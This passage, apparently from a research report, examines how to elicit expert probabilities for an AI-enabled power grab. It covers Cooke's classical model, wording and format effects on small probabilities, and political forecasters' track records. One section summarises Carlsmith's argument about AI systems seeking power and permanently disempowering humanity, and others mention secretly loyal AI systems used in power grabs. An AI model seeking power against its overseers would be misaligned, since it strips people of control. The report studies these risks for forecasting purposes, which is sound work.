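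The answers to the target questions would be the ideal test, but they seldom arrive in time, if at all, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation. They set the weights on 80% of a study's calibration questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten calibration questions has 45 splits. In this test, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The typical ratio fell to 1.4.

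Out of sample, the accuracy score of the performance-weighted panels was only about 75% of that of the equally weighted ones, a shortfall Colson and Cooke call the out-of-sample penalty. The performance-weighted panels still scored higher overall because their information scores were about twice as high.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies but again scored lower on accuracy, with a mean of 0.43 against 0.54. Cooke and his coauthors don't regard this as a real loss, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. In their view, performance weights make the ranges much narrower with almost no loss of calibration.

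That seems right for someone who needs a usable range for, say, sea-level rise, but it is less persuasive for power grabs. If a panel's 90% range for some relevant quantity is very wide, that may be the most honest answer the panel can give. In that case, the organisers don't need a method whose advantage is that it narrows ranges.

The same paper also reports how close the panels' central estimates came to the truth. The usual shortcut is to average the experts' medians. This produced errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted panels' medians, and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted panels' medians. In one case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, the average of their medians was 533, and both kinds of combined distribution had a median near 200. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 gives 1.13, so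 most of the improvement comes from combining whole distributions, and performance weights add a further 13% or so. Even that may flatter them, since the weights came from the same questions. On the other hand, Colson and Cooke cite an out-of-sample analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. (The predictions come from overlapping splits of 62 studies, so they are very far from being 75 million independent tests.)

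*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) uses a different test to check whether some experts really are better than others or were just lucky. It shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times per study, so that each "scrambled expert" was a random mix of real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were only luck, a real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Skill at giving ranges therefore persists from one question to the next, at least within a single sitting and a single subject.

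### The dispute over equal weights

In 2008, Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the model would still perform well out of sample. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, a result that chance could easily produce. Of two larger analyses by Lin and Cheng using the same technique, one found a significant advantage for performance weights and the other found none.

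Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave an example with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the panel's forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel's forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests the panel on the removed tails, which it now gives only a 32% chance. The same thing happens in reverse when the analyst removes a heads. Over ten tosses, the panel looks about 100 times worse than it would have with its original 50% forecast.

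The reply is correct about the bias, which arises because removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly. But it also shows that the weights can depend heavily on single questions. In Cooke's own data from a nuclear safety study, one expert had 77% of the weight with all 23 calibration questions, and removing a single question could raise this to 100% or lower it to 41%. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method of weighting but can't validate any particular set of weights. De Nooy's (2025) bachelor's thesis on the same 49 studies, *Cooke's Classical Model*, included a robustness check, which found that results are steadier with more experts and, for some weighting schemes,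 with more questions.

The advice on how to split the questions has changed too. In 2013 Cooke recommended using fewer than half of them to set the weights and keeping at least eight for the test. In 2017 Colson and Cooke settled on using 80% to set the weights, which leaves two test questions out of ten. The result does not seem to depend on this choice. In an analysis that averaged over splits of every size, performance weights did better in 45 of 62 earlier studies, about the same proportion as before, and any remaining bias from small test sets should count against performance weights.

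In two 2015 articles, Bolger and Rowe raised a different objection, arguing that only experimental evidence will show whether unequal weights are useful. The studies in Cooke's database are applications in which the analysts chose the experts, wrote the calibration questions and mostly believed in the method. An experiment could assign experts and questions to panels at random, and could also check whether analysts tend to write questions that favor the method. Hanea and Nane reply by citing a challenge from Cooke, who had listed conditions that a rational way of combining judgments should meet, such as open data and empirical testing, and asked critics to name another that the classical model violates. As far as Hanea and Nane know, nobody has. This is a fair debating point, but it isn't experimental evidence that unequal weights are useful.

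In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues reanalysed 13 questions from the Great Barrier Reef test of the IDEA protocol, using answers from 58 experts in eight randomly assigned groups. Across the groups, most kinds of performance weighting had the same median accuracy score as equal weighting, 0.36, while the better versions raised the information score from 1.14 to around 1.6. In some groups, however, the performance-weighted best guesses were further from the truth than those of the median individual. They conclude that performance weights can help but offer no guarantee, and that the weights are mainly useful for checking which way of combining answers works best for a given panel. They also noticed that a single answer can change the accuracy score sharply. The best participant scored 0.53 out of a possible 0.93 only because one true value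 fell outside the range given.

Cooke's side has largely accepted this last conclusion. Colson and Cooke suggest that if performance weights win in-sample but lose in cross-validation, the organisers might use equal weights for that study. In one of their 33 studies, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights won in-sample but lost in cross-validation at every split size. It would make sense for a panel on power grabs to adopt this rule before anyone sees the answers, because if the organisers chose the weights afterwards, they could appear to be picking the result they wanted.

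### Yes/no events

All of this evidence concerns quantities, but "will there be an AI-enabled power grab by 2040?" is a yes/no question. Experts answer it with a probability, such as 4%, and there is no true value that could fall inside or outside an expert's range. Cooke proposed a version of the model for yes/no questions in 1991, but Hanea and Nane report that it has few applications and that the standard software doesn't include it.

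In this version, experts sort events into probability classes, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For each class, the analyst compares the stated probability with the share of events that happened, using the same kind of mismatch measure as before, and adds up the results. A second score replaces the information score and rewards experts for using probabilities near 0 or 1, since an expert who always answers 50% tells the analyst little.

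Scoring probabilities instead of percentiles spreads the calibration questions thinly. With percentiles, every question goes into one tally of four intervals, but with five probability classes, 20 questions leave about four per class. Suppose that the events an expert puts in the 10% class really happen 30% of the time. There is still a 24% chance that none of the four happens, which would look fine. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 34% chance of seeing at least one happen. To catch the bad expert about 80% of the time, while wrongly flagging a good one less than 5% of the time, the analyst needs about 25 questions in that class alone, or 125 across all five. Few professors or AI executives will answer that many. The very small probabilities that experts might give for a power grab would require even more questions.

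Cooke strongly advises against weighting experts by their Brier scores instead. He imagines two forecasters who each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, with 100 days at 5%, 100 at 15%, and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it never rains on the days at 45% or below and always rains on the days at 55% or above. The second forecaster is badly miscalibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke takes this as proof that the score is unsuitable for weighting experts.

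Someone planning a picnic would still hire the second forecaster. The Brier score rewards discrimination and Cooke's accuracy score doesn't, so the choice between them depends on what the score is for. If the organisers want to know which of 50 countries are most at risk of a power grab, they should care a lot about discrimination. If they want one probability that a government can use without adjusting it, Cooke's preference for calibration makes more sense.

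Organisers could also try to avoid yes/no questions. Weights based on how well experts estimate quantities may not suit a yes/no target. Hanea and Nane warn that good performance on one type of task may not transfer to another, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between quantities.

Turning the target into a quantity creates a different problem. Suppose the question is how many countries will have an AI-enabled power grab by 2040. An expert who thinks there is a 4% chance of even one and an expert who thinks the chance is 0.01% both have to answer 0 for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Asking for the year of the first power grab also fails, because an expert who thinks one will probably never happen has no median year to give.

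A panel could use the classical model to estimate quantities on which a power grab might depend, such as the share of a country's armed drones that will operate without human approval in 2035, or how many months the leading AI company will be ahead of its nearest competitor. Someone would still have to work out the probability of a power grab from those estimates.

### Panels on politics

The model has been applied to political risks a few times. The 49 studies tabulated in Cooke and colleagues' 2019 paper include a panel on political violence with 16 experts and 21 calibration questions, one on geopolitics with 9 experts and 16 questions, and one on terrorism with 7 experts and 10 questions. *Structured Expert Judgement in Adversarial Risk Assessment* (Werner and Ismail, 2021) applies the model to geopolitical risk for insurance underwriters, who have to price events with poor or missing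 historical data.

The available results are mixed. In the terrorism study, the expert with the best combined score had an accuracy score of only 0.02. The panel scored 0.06 with equal weights and 0.39 with performance weights, which also did better in cross-validation, by a ratio of 1.3. In the political violence study, the most accurate expert had one of the lowest scores among the most accurate experts in all the studies. The length of the test may be part of the reason, since the same overconfidence shows more clearly over 21 questions than over ten. Ranges for political violence may also be hard to estimate.

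These studies are the least documented. The paper lists their sources as work in preparation, a presentation and unpublished data. None of the 49 studies is described there as being about coups or AI, and nobody seems to have published a classical-model study of an AI-enabled power grab.

### Calibration questions for a power-grab panel

A panel on power grabs would need calibration questions about coups, about leaders who escape legal limits, and about AI. All of them should ask for quantities, so that percentiles make sense. These are some possibilities:

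| Topic | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts | How many coup attempts will a named dataset record worldwide in the next 24 months? | The number is small, so the three percentiles crowd together |
| Coup attempts | What percentage of the attempts it records for 1990–2010 succeeded? | Specialists may remember the answer |
| Emergency powers | How many governments will declare a nationwide state of emergency in the next 12 months? | Floods and epidemics count as well |
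| Emergency powers | Of those declared in a given past year, what percentage were still in force a year later? | The organisers may have to count for themselves |
| AI milestones | What will be the highest score on a named hacking benchmark on a set date? | Scores can't exceed 100%, and a good model may get there early |
| AI milestones | How many months will it take for a freely downloadable model to match today's best score? | The answer may come too late to set the weights |

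Most of these questions are due to resolve within two years, which is slow for a panel that wants its answer this spring. The organisers could publish equally weighted results first and add the weighted ones later. They could also use questions about recent but unpublished figures.

A mixed list can also give a generalist more weight than specialists who are better on their own subjects. Suppose a panel answers ten questions on politics and ten on AI. The coup scholar's ranges contain 9 of the 10 political answers but only 5 of the 10 AI answers, and the AI researcher's results are the reverse. If the misses divide evenly between high and low, both have a tally of 3, 7, 7 and 3, which gives an accuracy score of 0.10. A generalist whose ranges contain 8 of the 10 answers on each subject has a tally of 2, 8, 8 and 2 and scores 0.62. If their information scores are equal, the generalist gets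 about six times as much weight as either specialist.

This might be what the organisers want, since the target question needs both kinds of knowledge. But it could also remove the only people on the panel who understand either half of the problem. Hanea and Nane suggest a balanced set of questions when an elicitation spans several disciplines, or separate panels with their own questions if there is enough money. Separate panels look better for power grabs, because each specialist could then answer the part of the problem on which the organisers have tested them.

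### Whether skill carries over

According to Hanea and Nane, the whole method assumes that performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the target questions. Cross-validation supports a narrower claim, because it uses some calibration questions to predict results on others from the same list. It shows that an expert who gives good ranges for six facts about coups will tend to give good ranges for a seventh. Unlike those questions, the target question on a power-grab panel is about a kind of event nobody has ever seen.

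Researchers have used the method on new combinations before. Hanea and Nane mention a study of a parasite that had begun to infect a species of oyster for which there were no data. The organisers asked calibration questions about the same parasite in a different oyster, and about a related parasite in the same oyster. An AI-enabled power grab could be treated similarly, as a familiar kind of event (a coup) carried out by unfamiliar means (advanced AI).

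But the oyster study could rely on biology working in much the same way in both species, whereas AI might remove the need for soldiers' cooperation, which decided past coups. The experts who do best on questions about past coups could be those who best understand how coups work when soldiers can refuse. They may not be better than anyone else at judging what happens when soldiers no longer matter, and they might be worse if their accuracy came from staying close to the historical frequencies.

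One part of the skill probably does carry over: the habit of giving ranges wide enough to match one's ignorance. Emil's problem is overconfidence, not a lack of facts about coups, and an expert who is overconfident about 20 quantities that can be checked is unlikely to be more modest about one that can't. Calibration questions therefore seem more useful for identifying overconfident experts like Emil than for choosing between Dara and Farah.

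The most common version of the model could undo even this benefit. It uses item weights, which keep each expert's accuracy score but recalculate the information score for every question, including the target questions. An expert who gives a wider range on a question therefore gets less weight on it. This makes sense for ordinary subjects, where people usually give wider ranges because they know less than their colleagues. On a question about AI and power, though, the expert with the widest range may be the only one who has noticed how little anybody knows, and item weights would then give more influence to the colleagues who haven't. A panel on power grabs should use global weights, which set each expert's information score from the calibration questions alone, and publish the equally weighted answer alongside the weighted one.

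## Experiments on how wording and format change small probabilities

Calibration questions can identify overconfident experts, but an expert's answer also depends on how the organisers word the question and what kind of number they ask for. For very unlikely events, asking for the number in a different format can change the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Percentages and odds

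In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various global disasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers looked reasonable because they fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the specialists' (6% and 3%).

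The institute then asked the same group again, but first showed them ten known probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. Respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
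| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This test changed both the response format and the examples. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers removed the smallest examples from the list, and several respondents picked the smallest one remaining. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything on this page", in which case the 1 in 30 million figure depended more on the list than on their views about AI.

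In other experiments, psychologists had people estimate the chances of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". The scale alone strongly affected the size of the estimates, even when people saw risks for comparison. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

A likely reason is that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and see odds like 1 in a million when they read about lotteries. Someone who thinks a disaster is possible but extremely unlikely might write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million" on another and mean the same thing. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers that she was an optimist about AI but put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. The median American may think similarly. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier survey in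 which the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was also around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

Researchers can check which format gives better answers about ordinary causes of death, but not about extinction. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. So examples can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and sometimes make it more accurate. But this was one person answering one question, and stings have a base rate, unlike unprecedented catastrophes.

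A smaller estimate isn't necessarily a more careful one. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that an estimate of a very small risk has to allow for errors in the theory, model and calculation behind it. Suppose an expert's argument puts the chance of a power grab at 1 in 30 million, but the expert thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the expert's overall probability should be at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times higher. The paper also points out that people sometimes have good grounds for tiny probabilities, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery. Lottery organisers know exactly how the draw works, though, and experts don't have that kind of knowledge about power grabs.

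As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the odds test on superforecasters or specialists. The effect on them is probably smaller, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many specialists already had a number in mind. But even a ratio a thousand times smaller than the public's would be about 600. Experts' answers vary enough for an effect of that size to be possible. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. That range may reflect both disagreement about AI and different habits with small numbers.

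### Listing the ways an event could happen

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which they call its support. If *s*(*H*) is the support for a hypothesis and *s*(*A*) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of the hypothesis is

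*s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)).

Listing the cases that a description covers, which is called unpacking, generally raises the probability people assign to it, because they think of cases they would otherwise have overlooked. For example, people assign a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes".

Suppose an expert assigns a support of 1 to a power grab and 24 to no power grab, which gives a probability of 1/25, or 4%. If the question mentions military coups, takeovers by elected leaders and plots by company executives, and this doubles the support for a power grab, the answer rises to 2/26, or 7.7%. If the question instead lists what might stop a power grab, such as courts, mutinous soldiers and rival companies, and this doubles the support for no power grab, the answer falls to 1/49, or 2%. The organisers could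 nearly quadruple the expert's answer by choosing which side to spell out, without writing anything false.

Participants might take a list as a hint about what the researchers think is likely. To remove that hint, Tversky and Koehler told people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

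The theory implies that people's probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. A panel could check for this by asking half its members how likely a power grab is and the other half how likely it is that none will happen.

Tetlock found that political experts are susceptible to unpacking too. He ran scenario exercises as part of his study of 284 experts (Tetlock and colleagues summarise its main findings). Specialists on Canada, for instance, judged the chances of several possible futures for the country, some involving Quebec's secession, and worked through detailed accounts of how each could happen. The accounts made the futures seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities for them added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest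 among experts who drew on many different ideas, although they were otherwise the better forecasters.

This is a problem for the "investigate" step of the IDEA protocol. Experts who are new to AI-enabled power grabs need to read about how one might happen, and the best material is full of vivid scenarios. Reading it will probably raise their estimates, partly because they have learned something and partly because they have just imagined the event in detail.

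### How many outcomes the form lists

Fox and Clemen described a related bias in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They think a typical respondent starts by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjusts too little. The respondent would start at 50% for each of two outcomes, or 10% for each of ten.

The wording of a question can suggest a number of outcomes even if the form doesn't list any. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, some people estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes (hotter or not). Others estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across the questions of this type, 49% of people who saw the second kind of wording gave exactly the equal share (one seventh for Sunday), compared with 19% of those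 who saw the first. Wording also affected estimates when participants had some evidence. Those who had read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter gave a median chance of success of 40% with one wording and 23% with the other.

Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found the same but weaker effects on most of the probability questions, including the one about the job applicant. They didn't find consistent support for the effects when people chose between bets. Wording therefore seems to change the probabilities people state more reliably than the bets they choose.

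Even a slight tendency to divide probability equally among the listed options can greatly inflate a small probability. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a weighted combination of the support for an event and an equal share. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a power grab is 1%, but puts 10% of the weight on equal shares. On a yes/no form, the answer is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. If the form lists a power grab as one of ten possible futures, the answer is 1.9%. If it lists five futures and four are different kinds of power grab, the four answers add up to 8.9%.

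### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Organisers can also make an estimate too low by asking about a series of steps that must all happen and multiplying the answers. The best-known example in AI is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems seek power against their designers' intentions and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. This is a different danger from a power grab by people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. Hadshar quotes the first four probabilities, which multiply to about 14%.

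| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable, strategically aware AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
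| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Critics of the draft suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which almost any event looks unlikely when divided into enough stages, because few people will give a stage 99% even when they should. If six stages each have a true probability of 99%, the product is 94%, but if a cautious expert gives each one 90%, it is 53%. People may also estimate later stages without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. In a world where AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, many reassuring assumptions about governments and companies have already turned out wrong. The product also leaves out routes to catastrophe that skip one of the premises.

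Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He thought routes outside the premises might add a percentage point or two. To check for bias, he restated the argument in an appendix with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. The negative form is a useful test because a catastrophe that requires all six premises to be true won't happen if any one is false. An expert who lists six ways to be safe may therefore overestimate safety. Carlsmith was unsure of his 5% estimate, giving a range from 0.1% to 40%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

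Some evidence from practice also supports Carlsmith. Forecasters of geopolitical events often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps usually corrects this. A group of superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises in 2023 arrived at a lower overall risk than he had. But because they used the same premises, their result can't show whether the format itself lowers estimates.

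Splitting a question doesn't always lower the answer. Hadshar also reports a survey taken after the persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% when the same people had made no such assumption. If they had also put the chance of such AI by 2070 at 50%, multiplying would have given 0.5%, more than double their direct answer. (The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, and medians don't multiply exactly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

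### Two versions of a power-grab question

Suppose a panel wants the probability of an AI-enabled power grab in a particular country by 2040. The organisers could ask for it in either of these ways:

- **By route:** "What is the percentage chance of each of the following by 2040: a military coup using AI-controlled weapons; a head of government using AI to escape legal limits; a company executive taking power through secretly loyal AI systems; any other AI-enabled power grab?"
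- **By step:** "What is the chance that AI becomes capable enough by 2040? If so, that a small group controls it? If so, that the group tries to seize power? If so, that nobody stops it? If so, that the result meets the definition of a power grab?"

If the routes don't overlap, an expert with consistent beliefs would get the same probability from both versions. A real expert might answer 2%, 3%, 1% and 1% to the first version, which add up to 7%, and 60%, 30%, 20%, 30% and 50% to the second, which multiply to 0.54%. These answers are invented, but each seems plausible, and the first result is about 13 times the second.

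The gap is predictable because the first version names several routes and asks for percentages in four boxes, which encourages the expert to enter something above zero. The second makes the expert name five obstacles, and any excess caution compounds when the steps are multiplied. Its third step also asks for a single number, which makes it easy to overlook that dozens of people might be in a position to try over the years. Murray and colleagues' general method for estimating AI risks also works by steps, so it would face the same problem if applied to power grabs.

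### Remedies

Comparison risks are the easiest remedy to add to a questionnaire, but people's answers still depend on the format. In the experiments with different scales, comparison risks reduced the worst overestimates of rare events, but estimates on one scale were no better correlated with ratings on another. Organisers who use them should include risks much smaller than any answer they expect, and should ask people who pick the smallest value whether they mean it.

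According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people's lower and upper probabilities also depend on which outcomes are listed. Asking for a lowest and a highest plausible probability, as IDEA does, may therefore not stop people who are unsure from giving each outcome an equal share. Asking for frequencies looks somewhat better, because *Support Theory* reports that the total for an event's parts exceeds the figure for the whole by less when people judge how often something happens than when they judge its probability. An organiser could therefore ask, "Out of 1,000 countries in this position, in how many would a power grab happen?"

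Under the weighted model in *Interior Additivity*, subtracting one answer from another should cancel the pull towards equal shares. Suppose the expert who believes the chance of a power grab is 1%, but answers 5.9% on a yes/no form, also thinks that the chance of a recession is 20% and that the two can't both happen. This expert would answer 23.9% for "a recession or a power grab" and 23% for a recession alone. Both answers include the same five points from equal shares, so the difference is 0.9%, close to the true belief. But most people round to the nearest 5%, and this expert would probably say 25% both times, making the difference zero. The method therefore looks much more practical for common events than for rare ones.

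The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which formats work. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes plans to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. The institute was also testing new ways of asking for tiny probabilities, and was considering asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. A year later, Karger said early results from a few hundred people showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but wasn't sure the finding would hold up.

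Until someone shows that one format is best, a power-grab panel could randomly assign its members to the two versions above and publish both results. Karger advises people who use such forecasts to check whether their decision would change if the probability were 0.3% instead of 3%. A government considering whether to require two officials to approve every order to its armed drones can go ahead if it would do so at either probability. If it would do so only at 3%, it has to decide which version of the question it trusts.

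## The record of political experts' forecasts

The answer organisers get to a question about power grabs depends on whom they ask as well as how they word it. Researchers have scored political experts' forecasts since the 1980s, and the results range from barely better than guessing to very good. They vary partly because the experts differ, and partly because the questions and working conditions do.

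### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people whose work involved political or economic prediction, including academics, journalists and intelligence analysts. They made roughly 28,000 forecasts, mostly about the next one to five years, and Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

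Tetlock compared the experts with several benchmarks. The results below come from Collins, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary (also titled *Expert Political Judgment*), and *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), a Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

| Benchmark | How the average expert compared |
|---|---|
| Chance (a third of the points on each outcome) | Slightly more accurate |
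| Berkeley undergraduates | Much more accurate |
| Professionals forecasting outside their own field | About as accurate |
| A rule that predicts more of the same | Slightly less accurate |
| Formal statistical models | Much less accurate |

The average expert in the book beat chance, though not by much. The experts' loss to the "more of the same" rule is more embarrassing, because anyone can apply that rule without knowing the subject. People often cite the book as proof that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it didn't show this. Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Britain to leave the European Union, used the book to cast doubt on the experts who opposed leaving, as Tetlock recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton.

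Overconfidence can make a knowledgeable expert's forecasts score worse than chance. Suppose a question has three possible outcomes, and the one an expert considers most likely happens half the time, compared with a third of the time for a random guess. If the expert always gives that outcome 80% and the other two 10% each, the squared errors add up to 0.06 when the expert is right and 1.46 when the expert is wrong, for an average of 0.76. Lower scores are better, and giving each outcome a third scores 0.67 without any knowledge. The expert could have scored 0.63 by answering 50%, 25% and 25%. Tetlock's experts were often overconfident. When they were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

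The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately asked hard and controversial questions. Tetlock avoided questions that experts would find dumb, and so left out the matters on which a field agrees. Collins adds that the list of answers favoured random guessing, since it contained no absurd outcomes for an expert to rule out. This is a good defence of experts in general, but it gives little support to a panel on power grabs, where there is no settled body of knowledge for easy questions to test.

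The experts' politics, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock called the two types hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory and are quick to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many theories and sources and are more willing to say "maybe". Foxes did better than chance and sometimes better than the "more of the same" rule, while hedgehogs did clearly worse than chance. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs were especially weak on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

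Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Bayes' theorem specifies how much people should revise their beliefs after an outcome, given the odds they had put on it beforehand. When a forecast failed, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. When a forecast succeeded, foxes revised theirs by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%.

Organisers can still include hedgehogs on a panel. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. This works only if the hedgehogs have different big theories, so a power-grab panel full of people who think AI will soon transform everything wouldn't benefit. Inviting famous experts looks like a bad idea, since LeCompte notes that the experts with the most media attention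 tended to be the most overconfident.

### Analysts, officials and social scientists

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) found a far better record in a Canadian government intelligence unit. The study covered 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two specialists from outside the unit then checked what had happened.

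The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the base rate. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the best forecasters in Tetlock's study explained about 20%. Their main fault was underconfidence. Based on the correction that best fitted their record, events they rated at 75% happened about 90% of the time.

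These figures leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because the coders couldn't tell clearly whether the event had happened. When Mandel and Barnes included the unclear cases as partial outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, so leaving them out made the analysts look only slightly more accurate. Still, the analysts were professionals writing for senior officials, and about a fifth of their numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly. Forecasts about a leader gradually escaping legal limits would probably have this problem more often.

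A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used phrases such as "likely" that could be translated into numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated but underconfident. American intelligence has a more mixed record. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites two studies. In one, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first and later improved. In the other, 99 forecasts on various subjects were poorly calibrated overall. The accuracy of most agencies' forecasts is unknown because, as *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes, the agencies don't track it.

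Friedman's own study is much larger. It covers 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending four defence colleges, drawn from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each person was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the probability that each one was true, which produced 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

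The officials were extremely overconfident. Statements they rated at 90% were true less than 60% of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The statements they rated higher were more often true, so they had some relevant knowledge, but overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. Their forecasts were, if anything, worse than their answers about current facts.

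These were quick survey answers, which Friedman presents as a measure of intuition. Officials would put more work into a real decision. But experts on some elicitation panels, such as the AI workshop that Murray and colleagues ran, don't get much more time.

Friedman also tested a brief remedy for overconfidence. A random group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been, and then scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. This is a real improvement for so little training, but the trained group still did worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

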